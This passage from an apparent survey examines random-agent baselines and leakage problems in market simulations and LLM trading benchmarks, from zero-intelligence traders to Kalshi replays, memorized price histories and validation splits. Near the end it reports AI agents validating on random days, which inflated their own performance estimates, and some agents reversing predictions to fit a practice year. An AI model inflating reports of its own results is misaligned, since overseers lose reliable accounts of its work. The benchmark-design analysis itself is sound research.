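This is a strong objection to the claim about real markets. Sunder later wrote of traders who have the judgement to avoid losses, though he considers this condition so weak that it hardly differs from a budget limit. In a simulation, the code shows whether the environment or the trader imposes the limit. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), for example, runs a double auction between three language-model buyers and three sellers, and its instructions tell buyers that any bid above their value is invalid. The environment therefore prevents buyers from overpaying, and a model deserves no credit for avoiding it. That auction has only one round, however, so random traders would not get the repeated attempts that helped them in Gode and Sunder's markets.

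### When random traders miss the equilibrium price

Gode and Sunder also reported that ZI-C prices converged towards equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that this convergence depended on Gode and Sunder's choice of markets. When supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price can be far from equilibrium, and a probability calculation predicts the difference.

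Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains why random traders can end up near the equilibrium price without competition pushing them there. A trade requires a random bid to meet or exceed a random ask, so prices fall in the range where the two overlap. When the supply curve rises about as steeply as the demand curve falls, the equilibrium price lies near the middle of that range and trade prices are distributed roughly symmetrically around it, so their average is close to equilibrium.

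Suppose that ten sellers each have a cost of $50 and five buyers each value a unit at $100. Competition between the sellers should push the price down to $50. Random sellers never ask for less than $50 and random buyers never bid more than $100, so every trade is priced between the two. If one random bid meets one random ask, and either is equally likely to have come first, the average price is $75, which is 50% above equilibrium. Yet every trade creates $50 of surplus, so efficiency reaches 100% once all five buyers have bought a unit.

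Even in symmetric markets, ZI-C traders' prices are close to equilibrium only on average. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how much prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for ZI-C traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a simple program that learned which prices others accepted.

Cliff and Bruten proposed a modest improvement called zero-intelligence-plus, or ZIP. A ZIP trader starts with a random profit margin, raises it when recent trades suggest that it could get a better price, and lowers it when it risks missing a trade. In some markets, ZIP's profit dispersion was about a tenth of ZI-C's. ZIP traders produced human-like prices in asymmetric markets where random traders did not, so such prices are better evidence of adaptation than high efficiency in any market.

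### A giveaway strategy against published trading programs

Researchers then competed to build better traders. IBM's GDX, which estimates how likely other traders are to accept each price, appeared to beat ZIP, and a later program called Adaptive Aggressive (AA) appeared to beat GDX. Researchers usually based these rankings on a few thousand simulated sessions in a small number of markets.

In *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) repeated the comparisons on a much larger scale and added two very simple scripts. Giveaway always quotes its limit price, which is its value if it is buying or its cost if it is selling. Shaver improves on the best current price by one cent if it can do so without a loss. Including ZI-C, the study compared six strategies in fifteen pairs.

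Each market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers. For every pair, Cliff and Rollins tried all 19 mixtures from 1:19 to 19:1 and ran 1,000 sessions of each. They did this in two simulators, one of which pauses the market while a trader computes its next price. In the other, traders run in parallel and a slow one can miss a deal. They also tested both fixed and moving equilibrium prices, for a total of 1,140,000 sessions. The strategy with the higher average profit per trader won the session. Giveaway won the following shares, in per cent:

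| Opponent | Pausing simulator, fixed price | Parallel simulator, fixed price | Pausing simulator, moving price | Parallel simulator, moving price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZI-C | 53 | 75 | 55 | 68 |
| ZIP | 57 | 68 | 62 | 52 |
| GDX | 35 | 59 | 58 | 71 |
| AA | 39 | 35 | 38 | 46 |
| Shaver | 40 | 41 | 40 | 44 |

Giveaway beat ZIP in all four settings and GDX in three. With 19,000 sessions per cell, the standard error is under 0.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain even its 52% win rate against ZIP. AA beat Giveaway in every setting, so the results don't show that intelligence is useless in these markets. The results are also based on sessions won, and a strategy that wins most sessions narrowly could still earn less in total.

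Giveaway makes money because each trade takes place at the earlier quote, which lets it accept good prices that other traders have found. Suppose a Giveaway buyer has a limit of $100 and the best ask is $85. It bids $100 but pays $85, so it earns $15. It earns nothing only when its own quote comes first and another trader accepts it.

Another simple script had already won a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990. It waited until bids and asks were close, then took the deal. Niu and Parsons report that it did well in a varied field of 30 programs but that markets became inefficient when most traders used it. Like Giveaway, it relied on other traders to find the price, so its profit depended on its opponents as well as its own strategy.

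The ranking of the published programs also depended on the simulator. GDX won 83% of its sessions against ZIP in the pausing simulator with a fixed price, but only 26% in the parallel one with a moving price. Running more sessions in the first setting would have made the 83% estimate more precise but would not have revealed the reversal. Cliff and Rollins used roughly symmetric supply and demand throughout, so the order might change again in other markets.

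A random agent may therefore be too weak a baseline for a benchmark. GDX and ZIP each beat ZI-C in three of the four settings, but Giveaway's results in the same markets cast doubt on whether those wins show skill. A tester can run several such scripts in the model's place, against the same opponents, and vary the market conditions.

### Language models in the same markets

Researchers have begun to run these experiments with language models. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates repeated double auctions in which households trade electricity. It compares a language model with random bidding and with a simple learning program that tries different prices and increasingly favours those that work. Over the first episodes, households traded more electricity with the language model than with either baseline,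 because the model didn't need trial and error.

The comparison with random bidding is more informative than the model's result alone. However, trading volume measures the performance of the market as a whole, and a trader can raise it by accepting worse prices. Giveaway would be a useful third baseline because it accepts any price that doesn't cause a loss. If Giveaway traded as much electricity as the model, the model's advantage over random bidding might come from generous bids.

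In the 1962 experiments that started this field, Vernon Smith found that people in a double auction soon trade near the equilibrium price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) replaces the people with language models of different families and capability levels and tests whether they also converge on that price. Cliff and Bruten's work suggests that in a symmetric market, an average price near equilibrium would not distinguish the models from ZI-C, but a narrow spread of prices would, and so would convergence in a market with a flat supply curve.

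Human behaviour is another possible yardstick. In laboratory markets for an asset that pays dividends, people often push the price far above the asset's value before it crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) concludes that language models behave differently from people in such experiments. Even a close match would not have proved that the models reason like people. Ladley describes a 2006 study by Duffy and Ünver, who tried to reproduce human bubbles with nearly random traders. Each bid combined a random number with an anchor, and the chance that a trader would be a buyer fell steadily over the session.

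## Random agents in prediction-market and live trading benchmarks

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays prices from a real exchange, whereas participants in the laboratory markets set every price. It runs a random agent alongside a language model. The random agent lost $5.13 and the model lost $110.62, but the model traded many more contracts and lost slightly less per contract.

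### Replayed order books from Kalshi

Kalshi is a US exchange for contracts on future events. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a Yes price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. A No contract does the reverse. Traders called makers post offers and wait for takers, who accept offers already in the order book.

PredictionMarketBench replays recorded order books, trades and outcomes from four episodes in January 2026: bitcoin's daily high (23 markets), New York's high temperature (six), college football (two) and an NFL game (two). The NFL episode lasts 67.4 hours and the others last 37.4 hours each. An agent starts each episode with $1,000 and can act every five minutes. Market orders trade immediately at the best available price, while limit orders can wait in the book. The simulator queues waiting orders behind the displayed volume and fills them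 from later recorded trades.

Takers pay a fee per contract of

fee = 0.07 × price × (1 − price)

This peaks at 1.75 cents for a 50-cent contract. Makers pay a quarter as much.

### The random agent's rule and results

At each step, the random agent has a 10% chance of acting. If it acts, it picks a random market with a quoted price, picks a side at random, and places a market order for one to three contracts. It can hold at most ten contracts on either side of a market. Arora and Malpani ran it once per episode with a fixed random seed.

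The comparison also includes gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and a classic trading script called Bollinger Bands. The script tracks the average price over the last 20 steps, buys when the price falls two standard deviations below that average, and sells or hedges when it rises two above. The table gives each agent's profit, with the number of contracts traded in brackets.

| Episode | Random agent | gpt-4.1-nano | Bollinger Bands |
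|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | −$2.89 (32) | −$64.79 (1,318) | +$64.10 (616) |
| New York temperature | −$0.75 (33) | +$7.49 (234) | +$0.87 (80) |
| College football | +$0.62 (3) | −$34.07 (145) | $0.00 (0) |
| NFL game | −$2.11 (15) | −$19.25 (380) | +$1.71 (18) |
| Total | −$5.13 (83) | −$110.62 (2,077) | +$66.68 (714) |
| Per contract | −6.2 cents | −5.3 cents | +9.3 cents |

The model traded 25 times as many contracts as the random agent, even though it was instructed to be conservative and trade only with a clear edge. A random agent that traded as much as the model would have lost about $128, at 6.2 cents per contract. Arora and Malpani also attribute the random agent's small loss mainly to its low activity.

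The per-contract figures don't show that the model was better, either. The model did better per contract only if the NFL game is included, and the random agent traded just 15 contracts in that game. Without it, the random agent lost 4.4 cents per contract and the model lost 5.4.

A fairer baseline would match the model's trading activity, as *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO* (2025) does for a trading program trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's "random entry/exit" strategy has the same turnover as the program and holds positions for about as long.

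The random agent has a 10% chance of acting at each five-minute step, so it should have attempted around 215 trades over the roughly 2,150 steps in the four episodes, but the results list only 45 orders. The position limit could have blocked some attempts, but not in the college football episode, where the agent traded three contracts in about 450 steps. Markets without quotes are another possible cause. Arora and Malpani do not explain the gap, but the cause could be identified from a log of rejected orders.

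### What a coin flip should lose on Kalshi

The random agent's expected loss is easy to calculate. Suppose the best offers let a taker buy Yes for 62 cents or No for 41 cents. Exactly one of the two will pay $1, so buying both costs $1.03 and returns $1. An agent that picks one side by coin flip therefore loses 1.5 cents on average before fees, whatever the true chance of the event. The extra 3 cents is the bid–ask spread, so

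expected loss per contract = half the spread + fee

With fees of about 1.7 cents, the agent in this example loses 3.2 cents per contract.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) reports that spreads in prediction markets are often 2 to 5 cents. Half the spread plus the highest fee is 2.75 to 4.25 cents, somewhat less than the 6.2 cents per contract that the random agent lost. Chance can easily explain the rest. A 50-cent contract held to settlement gains or loses 50 cents, so even if all 45 orders were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 7.5 cents per contract. The error is smaller for contracts with prices near 0 or 100 cents, but larger when several orders depend on the same event.

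A sound simulator might therefore produce the random agent's loss, but so could one that wrongly credited a few cents on every trade. Buying one Yes and one No contract at the same moment, the prediction-market version of a mirror-image trade, would be a much stricter test, because the loss should equal exactly the spread plus two fees. This test would still miss a settlement error that swapped the winner and the loser, since the pair would pay $1 either way.

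The coin-flip calculation assumes the agent buys equal numbers of contracts on each side. If it spent equal amounts of money instead, its result would also depend on how accurate the market's prices are. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. The average return was about −20%, and buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small positive return.

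Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, but a Yes contract costs 10 cents and a No contract costs 90 cents. Spending $90 on Yes buys 900 contracts that return $45 on average, a loss of 50%. Spending $90 on No buys 100 contracts that return $95 on average, a gain of about 6%. An agent that stakes $90 on a random side therefore loses about 22% on average, while an agent that buys one contract on a random side breaks even on average. A tester who used fixed dollar stakes could mistake a real bias in Kalshi's prices for a fault in the simulator.

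### Where the Bollinger profit could have come from

The script made 96% of its profit in the bitcoin episode. All 23 bitcoin markets depended on the same price over the same 37 hours, and a script that buys after falls does well when prices rebound and badly when they keep falling. The profit may have come only from bitcoin contracts happening to rebound in that period. In the other three episodes, the script traded 98 contracts and made $2.58.

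The script may also have earned money without predicting anything, because it mostly used limit orders, which wait for other traders to accept them, so it often avoided paying the spread. Bürgi and colleagues found that makers on Kalshi earn higher returns than takers. They explain this with a model in which takers have more extreme beliefs and accept worse prices to be sure of a trade. Makers paid no fees in their data, but PredictionMarketBench charges makers a small fee.

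A third possibility is that the simulator fills limit orders too easily. In the bitcoin episode, it filled 94.5% of what the script ordered, although each market had only about seven recorded trades an hour. Those trades happened without the script's orders in the book, and on a real exchange other traders might have responded to the orders by offering a better price or withdrawing. Arora and Malpani acknowledge that their simulator leaves out such reactions, delays, and some of the exchange's priority rules.

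When Zhang and colleagues ran language models on Kalshi, the exchange frequently rejected the models' real orders because nobody was offering contracts at the requested price. In their paper-trading mode, which uses live prices but simulated money, every order went through.

The random agent's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because it placed only market orders and never used the part of the simulator that handles waiting orders. A random market maker would test that part. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes one in its simulated exchange, where it posts random prices and competes with a trained market maker. If a random market maker also profited in the bitcoin episode, the script's profit would probably have come from the spread or generous fills rather than from its forecasts.

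Another check is to run the script on artificial prices that only appear to swing back. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) includes such a placebo, based on bid–ask bounce. Suppose a contract is always worth 50 cents, buyers offer 49 and sellers ask 51. The last traded price moves between 49 and 51 as takers sell and buy, so it seems to recover after each fall. A backtest will show a profit if it lets the script buy at the last price of 49 and sell at 51, but a real taker would have to buy at 51 and sell at 49.

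More runs on the same four episodes would add little information. Thousands of runs with new seeds would give a precise estimate of the random agent's average cost, but the Bollinger script would make the same trades every time. If the four episodes count as independent observations, the script's average profit is $16.67 with a standard error of $15.81, and the model's average loss is $27.66 with a standard error of $15.07. With so few observations, neither average is reliably different from zero. Arora and Malpani call for more events and time periods, and warn that repeatedly tuning agents on this small set would lead to overfitting.

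### Real-money trading without a random baseline

Prediction Arena avoids the simulator's problems by having models trade real money. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%, so an agent that made no trades would have beaten them. On Polymarket, another prediction market, Grok 4.1 Fast came first by making no trades between 9 February and 9 March. It broke even, while the other five models lost between 0.09% and 2.68%.

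The study compares the models with each other, not with random trading, so it can't separate trading costs from losses caused by poor choices. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to the accuracy of their predictions, citing the share of settled positions that made money. But that share depends on the prices a model pays. In a fair market, an agent that buys random contracts at 90 cents wins 90% of the time, one that buys at 10 cents wins 10% of the time, and both break even on average. GLM-4.7 finished first on Kalshi although it won only 30.9% of its settled positions, compared with 51.9% for the runner-up, Grok 4.20.

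Human traders are another possible baseline. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two large groups of agents that users set up to trade cryptocurrency, including 3,505 accounts that traded real money for 21 days. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices. The second group, which mostly traded simulated money at live prices, lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders, though those traders may have had no skill either.

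### LiveTradeBench's delay test

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) examines whether trading agents guess at random, but it did not run a random agent. Its 21 language models managed portfolios for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each model divided its money between cash and 15 US stocks, or between the Yes and No sides of ten Polymarket contracts. The models traded simulated money at live prices and paid no fees or spreads.

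Yu and colleagues then recalculated each model's returns as if it had held its portfolio from k days earlier. They argued that this delay should make no difference on average if a model picks its holdings at random, but should lower returns if the model responds to the market.

Let q(t) be the number of units of each asset the model holds on day t, and p(t) their prices. The delayed return for one day is

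r(t, k) = q(t − k) · [p(t + 1) − p(t)] / [q(t − k) · p(t)]

where the dot means multiplying each holding by its price or price change and adding up the results. Compounding the daily returns gives the total return CR(k), and the effect of the delay is

Δ(k) = CR(k) − CR(0)

A negative Δ(k) means that the delay reduced the return. Yu and colleagues tested delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. On Polymarket, delay lowered the average return by about 2%. On stocks, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03%, which they attribute to smoother price movements, but they report that longer delays lowered returns. They conclude that the models do not act randomly.

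The published formula compounds daily returns from day k to day T − k − 1, where k is the delay and T is the number of days. With T = 50, this covers all 50 days with no delay but only 18 with a 16-day delay. The models gained an average of 3.6% on stocks. A portfolio that earned this at a steady rate and never changed would show only 1.3% over 18 days, so Δ(16) would be −2.3 percentage points even though the delay had no effect. If the code follows the formula, the stock results for long delays are unreliable. Comparing the delayed and undelayed versions over the same days would fix this.

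The Polymarket result is harder to explain this way. The models lost an average of 22% there, so leaving out days should have reduced the loss and made delay look helpful. But the effect of about 2% is small next to the differences between models, whose returns ranged from −57.6% to +20.5%. The models also traded the same contracts on the same days and often made the same bets, so their 21 results are far from independent. On 13 October, for example, most of them switched from No to Yes on a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire after hopeful headlines, but the price barely moved and they made no profit.

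Even a clear loss from delay would show only that the timing of the holdings carried information. Agents with very different abilities can get the same result:

| Agent | Average effect of delay |
|---|---|
| Picks new holdings at random every day | None |
| Picks good stocks once and keeps them | None |
| Buys whatever rose yesterday, in a market with trends | Loss |
| Profits from orders filled at an old price | Loss |
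| Analyses today's news correctly | Loss |

A one-line trend-following script can therefore pass this test, and a skilled long-term investor can fail it. An agent can also pass without making a profit. Without fees or spreads, a random agent would break even on average if Polymarket's prices were fair, yet 17 of the 21 models lost money. The models may have responded to news and still traded badly. Wang tests which stocks an agent picks, rather than when it trades, by replacing them with random ones.

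*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026), a review of the field, points out that LiveTradeBench leaves out trading costs and execution details, so its returns are not evidence of what a real account would earn.

### Other names for random baselines

PredictionMarketBench calls its random agent "RandomAgent", and other studies use "random entry/exit", "noise agent" or "random". None of these benchmarks uses the term "random walk" for its agent. The agents' expected returns differ with their trading costs and market exposure.

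Some random baselines test realism rather than profit. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) simulates an economy of 100 agents and scores how closely it resembles a real one. Its "Random" agents scored 0.5 or less on each of four measures, while simple language-model agents scored between 35.6 and 75.8. This shows that random behaviour doesn't produce a realistic economy under these rules, but it doesn't show whether an agent could make money from a flaw in them. The random agents were also free to violate basic economic principles. Gode and Sunder showed with their markets how much one limit on random behaviour can matter, so random agents with a budget limit would be a stronger baseline.

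Tests on random-walk prices usually have other names too. Nikolopoulos uses the term "induced-null" environments for artificial markets that have no predictable returns but can keep realistic features such as calm and turbulent periods. He runs the whole trading process on many of these markets, from preparing the data to choosing a strategy and placing trades. He always measures profit on data from after the period used to choose the strategy, which guards against strategies that won by luck.

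If the process still earns statistically significant profits on the later data, Nikolopoulos rejects it as faulty. One possible cause is a program that scales each day's prices by the average for the whole period, which includes future days. Xu and colleagues add that such a result may be a false alarm, and that it doesn't show that a leak caused it.

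## Backtests whose answers the agent has already seen

A backtest with accurate prices, correctly dated news and no bugs can still reward memory instead of analysis, because the model's training text may include which stocks rose or fell in that period. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could correctly describe how Apple's share price moved in 2021 without searching the web.

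A random agent's score does not show whether another agent remembers the answers to a backtest. Suppose a share price rises or falls by $1 each week with equal probability, and an agent remembers the direction of one move in ten and guesses the rest at random. It gains $1 each time it remembers and nothing on average when it guesses, so it makes an average of 10 cents a week and wins 55% of its trades. A random agent doesn't use memory, so it still averages zero.

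Comparing a model with a random agent can mislead the tester, because a model that beats the random agent by 10 cents a week appears to have some skill. Matching the random agent's exposure and trading activity to the model's doesn't help, because the difference in profit still includes what the model earned from memory.

### How much models remember, and what it is worth

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested recall directly by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 a total of 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. A price within 1% of the right answer earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point. The models averaged 85% on prices. Questions about how a stock moved over several weeks gave half a point for the direction and half for the size of the move. The models averaged 90%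 on these, while guessing the direction by coin flip would have earned about 25%.

The quiz didn't measure how well the models could guess, because it had no questions about dates after their training cutoff (the date at which their training text ends). The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another study that tested models on dates before and after their cutoff. Those models recalled exact index levels and returns from before the cutoff but none from after it.

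Li, Zeng and colleagues also deliberately trained two small models, versions of Qwen and Llama, on data that contained the test answers. The training data covered the 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2020 to 2022, and the test covered January to June 2022. Qwen's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and Llama's from 55% to 77%. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth, so the extra training had taught the models what happened in 2022 rather than how to forecast.

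Memory may add less to a trading strategy's returns than these scores suggest. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models that score news headlines from a given year. Some were trained only on text from before that year, and others were also trained on later text. With the later text, one model's average return rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so about 14% of the higher return depended on that text. For another model, the return rose from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points, and the share was 39%.

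A model's memory can also change its trades without making them profitable. In *From Knowing to Doing*, the agent sees only numbers derived from prices and trading volumes. When the harness showed a real stock code, one model called the company a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more of its stock. When the harness hid the code but supplied the same numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

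The benchmark also includes a test in which the agent sees stock codes and its account, but no market data. With real codes, the model traded and had a median return of −0.16%. With invented codes, it stayed in cash. The model had evidently memorized the companies' reputations, but they did not help it in this test.

### Changing the facts

If an agent buys Nvidia because the company has reported strong earnings, it should reconsider when a tester changes the report to show a loss. An agent that buys because it remembers Nvidia's later rise will probably buy anyway.

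Li, Zeng and colleagues used this idea to test five published trading agents: FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023. For each of ten well-known US stocks, the researchers chose 30 dates between January 2022 and June 2023, based on major market events. They then altered or deleted events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and changed technical indicators and valuation ratios.

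FinMem made the same prediction despite the changes in 82% of cases, QuantAgent in 78%, FinAgent in 72%, FinCON in 71% and TradingAgents in 69%. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly recite remembered patterns.

However, an agent can also ignore the facts without remembering anything. If an agent randomly buys 80% of the time and sells 20%, two of its decisions match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, which is almost the same as TradingAgents' score. An agent that always buys scores 100%. The experiment needs a comparison with dates after October 2023. If the agents' decisions matched just as often on those dates, the cause would be a habit, such as a preference for buying famous stocks, and not memory.

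A low score is equally hard to interpret. Li, Zeng and colleagues propose a remedy called FactFin, in which the language model writes a trading program instead of making each decision itself. FactFin then searches for programs whose decisions change when the facts change. Across six assets, the chosen programs' decisions stayed the same in 24% to 34% of cases. An agent that picks buy, sell or hold at random with equal probability would keep the same decision 33% of the time, so this measure can't distinguish careful analysis from random trading.

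The researchers also compared the five agents' returns before and after the training cutoff. They chose two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above the interest rate by its volatility, were 51% to 62% lower.

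The agents' lack of memorized outcomes after the cutoff would explain this drop, but two periods with the same market return can differ in which stocks rose and how steadily. The paper's introduction goes further and claims that almost every agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff. The section on this experiment doesn't describe how such a baseline traded or what it earned.

In the same paper, however, TradingAgents earned more than buy-and-hold on all six assets tested, including Apple, Tesla and bitcoin, from July 2024 to June 2025. This period is also after the cutoff, so GPT-4o could not have remembered the prices. The gains might come from luck or market exposure, since five of the six assets rose over the year, but they don't fit the claim that the agents' profits depend on memory alone.

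### Retesting published agents over two decades

Hindsight can also enter a backtest through its designer, since a researcher who picks Tesla and Amazon for a test of past years already knows that both did well. Unlike the model's memory, this hindsight affects a random agent's returns, because a random agent that can only buy earns part of the stocks' rise.

Li, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtesting framework, FINSABER, to correct for such choices. They first reran FinMem and FinAgent on four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023, a period in which earlier work had reported good results. The table shows total returns in per cent.

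| Stock | Buy-and-hold | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem with GPT-4o | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5 | 61.8 | 19.9 | 5.3 | No trades |
| Netflix | 43.1 | 36.4 | 32.5 | 16.2 | 41.2 |
| Amazon | −13.3 | 4.9 | 2.8 | −20.1 | −6.1 |
| Microsoft | 21.2 | 23.3 | −7.1 | 12.8 | 21.4 |

Reruns of FinMem earned less than the original paper reported on all four stocks. They still clearly beat buy-and-hold on Tesla, but not on Netflix or Microsoft. The months tested fall before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so having read about a period doesn't guarantee that a model will profit from trading it.

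The researchers then extended the test to 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each stock's history covered. FinMem still led on Tesla, with an average annual return of 42% against 38% for buy-and-hold. On Netflix, buy-and-hold earned 24% a year, FinAgent 23% and FinMem 13%.

The final test covered more than 100 stocks. For each period, FINSABER started from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those later delisted, and selected stocks by fixed rules, such as drawing five at random. With random selection, buy-and-hold earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. When the rule selected recent winners, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year and buy-and-hold 9.9%, but FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold.

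FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6%, but chance could easily produce a figure that large (p = 0.35). FinMem's alpha was negative. Both agents took too little risk in good years and too much in bad ones. In years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, FinMem's Sharpe ratio was −0.97, compared with −0.28 for buy-and-hold.

Li, Cucuringu and colleagues didn't adjust for possible memorization, although almost all of the 20 years fall before GPT-4o's cutoff. Memorized outcomes should have helped the agents, so their failure to beat buy-and-hold is strong evidence against their skill. But the study doesn't show how much memorization contributed to the original results. Both the short and long tests cover years that may be in the model's training data, so the agents' advantage shrank for other reasons, such as the choice of stocks and dates.

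### Trading only after the training cutoff

StockBench uses only recent data. Chen and colleagues gave 13 language models $100,000 each to trade 20 large Dow Jones stocks from 3 March to 30 June 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. The models received prices, company data and up to five recent news articles per stock, and traded once a day for 82 days. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and averaged the results.

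The baseline was to invest equally in all 20 stocks at the start and hold them. This earned 0.4%, with a largest peak-to-trough drop of 15.2%. The abstract says that most models struggle to beat this baseline, but in the results eight of the 13 earned a higher return. The best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, earned 2.5%, and the worst, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, lost 2.8%.

Luck, unlike remembered prices, can explain these differences. The model Kimi-K2 earned 1.9% with 20 stocks, but in other tests it lost 4.6% with five, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with 30. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst models.

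The results also depended on the months tested. Every model did worse than buy-and-hold from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. Between the two periods, GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first.

Four months in one market can't show which models have skill. Suppose an agent truly beats buy-and-hold by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 5 points. It would take 25 years for the average gap to reach two standard errors. FINSABER has nearly that much data because it uses years the models have read about. StockBench also leaves out trading costs, which makes active trading look better than it would in a real account.

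A model whose training text runs to 2026 may have read about the spring of 2025, so Chen and colleagues plan to keep moving the test period forward. But *From Knowing to Doing* argues that this approach shortens the usable period with every new model and prevents old and new models from trading over the same days.

Testers also depend on developers for the cutoff dates. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months before the stated dates. This error is harmless for StockBench's method, because a period after the stated cutoff is also after the real one. But it can distort comparisons of results before and after the cutoff, because some months counted as "before" are missing from the model's knowledge.

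### Random validation days

An agent can also create a leak while building its own forecasting model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) describes tests by Everesteer, which runs a prediction platform. Agents received historical data on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, with the names and dates hidden. They had to write a program that ranked the contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the following 20 trading days.

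Each agent set aside part of its data to estimate how well its program would do, a step called validation. Everesteer then scored the program on four later periods of about a year each, which the agent could not use for training. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, so guessing would average 0 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

In 26 of the 28 runs where the agent chose its validation days at random, its estimate exceeded the private-test score by more than 0.2. For a typical test score of 0.11, that is an estimate above 0.31. In the 115 runs that kept the days in chronological order, the median estimate was 0.009 below the test score. When the instructions required a gap between the groups of days, no estimate was above the test score by more than 0.049.

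Choosing days at random causes this error because neighbouring days share most of their answers. The return to predict for Monday covers 20 daily price changes, and the return for Tuesday covers 19 of those changes plus a new one. If daily changes are independent, the two returns have a correlation of 0.95. The inputs for the two days are also nearly identical.

If an agent trains its program on Monday and Wednesday and validates it on Tuesday, the program can match Tuesday's inputs to Monday's similar ones and repeat Monday's answer. When an agent sets aside a random fifth of the days for validation, 96% of those days have at least one adjacent day in the training data. On days a year later, the program has no adjacent training days to copy from, so its score drops.

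A random agent would again fail to expose the problem, because random rankings average zero on both kinds of split. Testing on random-walk prices would expose it, since their 20-day returns overlap in the same way and a program that appears to predict them must be copying answers from nearby days.

In the tests covered by EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026), the agents chose to validate on random days, and only their own estimates were too high. Everesteer's private scores came from later periods that began at least 41 trading days after the training data ended. The article treats the result as a lesson in benchmark design, although the mistake was the agents' own. A benchmark that accepted their estimates would have rewarded it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used random days in 18 of 35 runs on seven of the ten prompts, while Claude Fable 5.1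 never did on those prompts. Several agents noticed the leak and chose a safer split.

The well-known general rule is to train on the past and test on the future. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, recommends this, and *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* says researchers should hold out whole periods, never random days.

A backtest that follows chronological order can still use an unrepresentative period. Everesteer also offered a public practice year, in which markets moved against the patterns in the training data. In the tests without betting, 96% of valid runs scored below zero in that year, but 98% scored above zero in all four private tests. In a separate experiment, agents bet virtual money on their programs, and eight reversed their predictions to fit the practice year. They lost 24 of their 25 bets on reversed predictions.

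### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recent data | Memory of the test period | Luck in a short sample from one market |
| Hidden names and dates | Memories that a name or date would trigger | Recognition of a period from its price patterns |
| Altered facts | Nothing by itself, but it identifies agents that ignore evidence | Uncertainty about whether memory or habit is the cause |
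| Chronological splits with a gap | Answers shared by neighbouring days | The language model's memory, and the risk of an unusual validation period |

Hiding names allows long tests on old data, but the tester has to check that the disguise works. *From Knowing to Doing* gave the disguised data to ten language models and asked them to identify the stocks and dates in 200 cases. The best model named the right stock in 3.0% of cases, and no model identified both the date (within seven trading days) and the stock (among five guesses) in more than 1.5%. Bencsik and colleagues didn't test whether a model could identify the period from their data.

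Hiding company names also rules out most news, because an article about a new iPhone identifies Apple even with the name removed. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well an agent reads the news, and reading the news is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

Changing the model avoids this problem. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes "point-in-time" models, whose training text stops before the test period. A tester can give them real names and news from 2022 because their training text doesn't include what happened next. But comparing their profits with another model's doesn't show how much of that model's profit came from memory, because the models also differ in ability.

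*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) keeps the original model and changes how it produces answers. Its method compares the model's output with and without the financial documents, to keep remembered price moves from affecting how the model reads those documents.

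## rta-bench-1: random futures and random stock choices as tests

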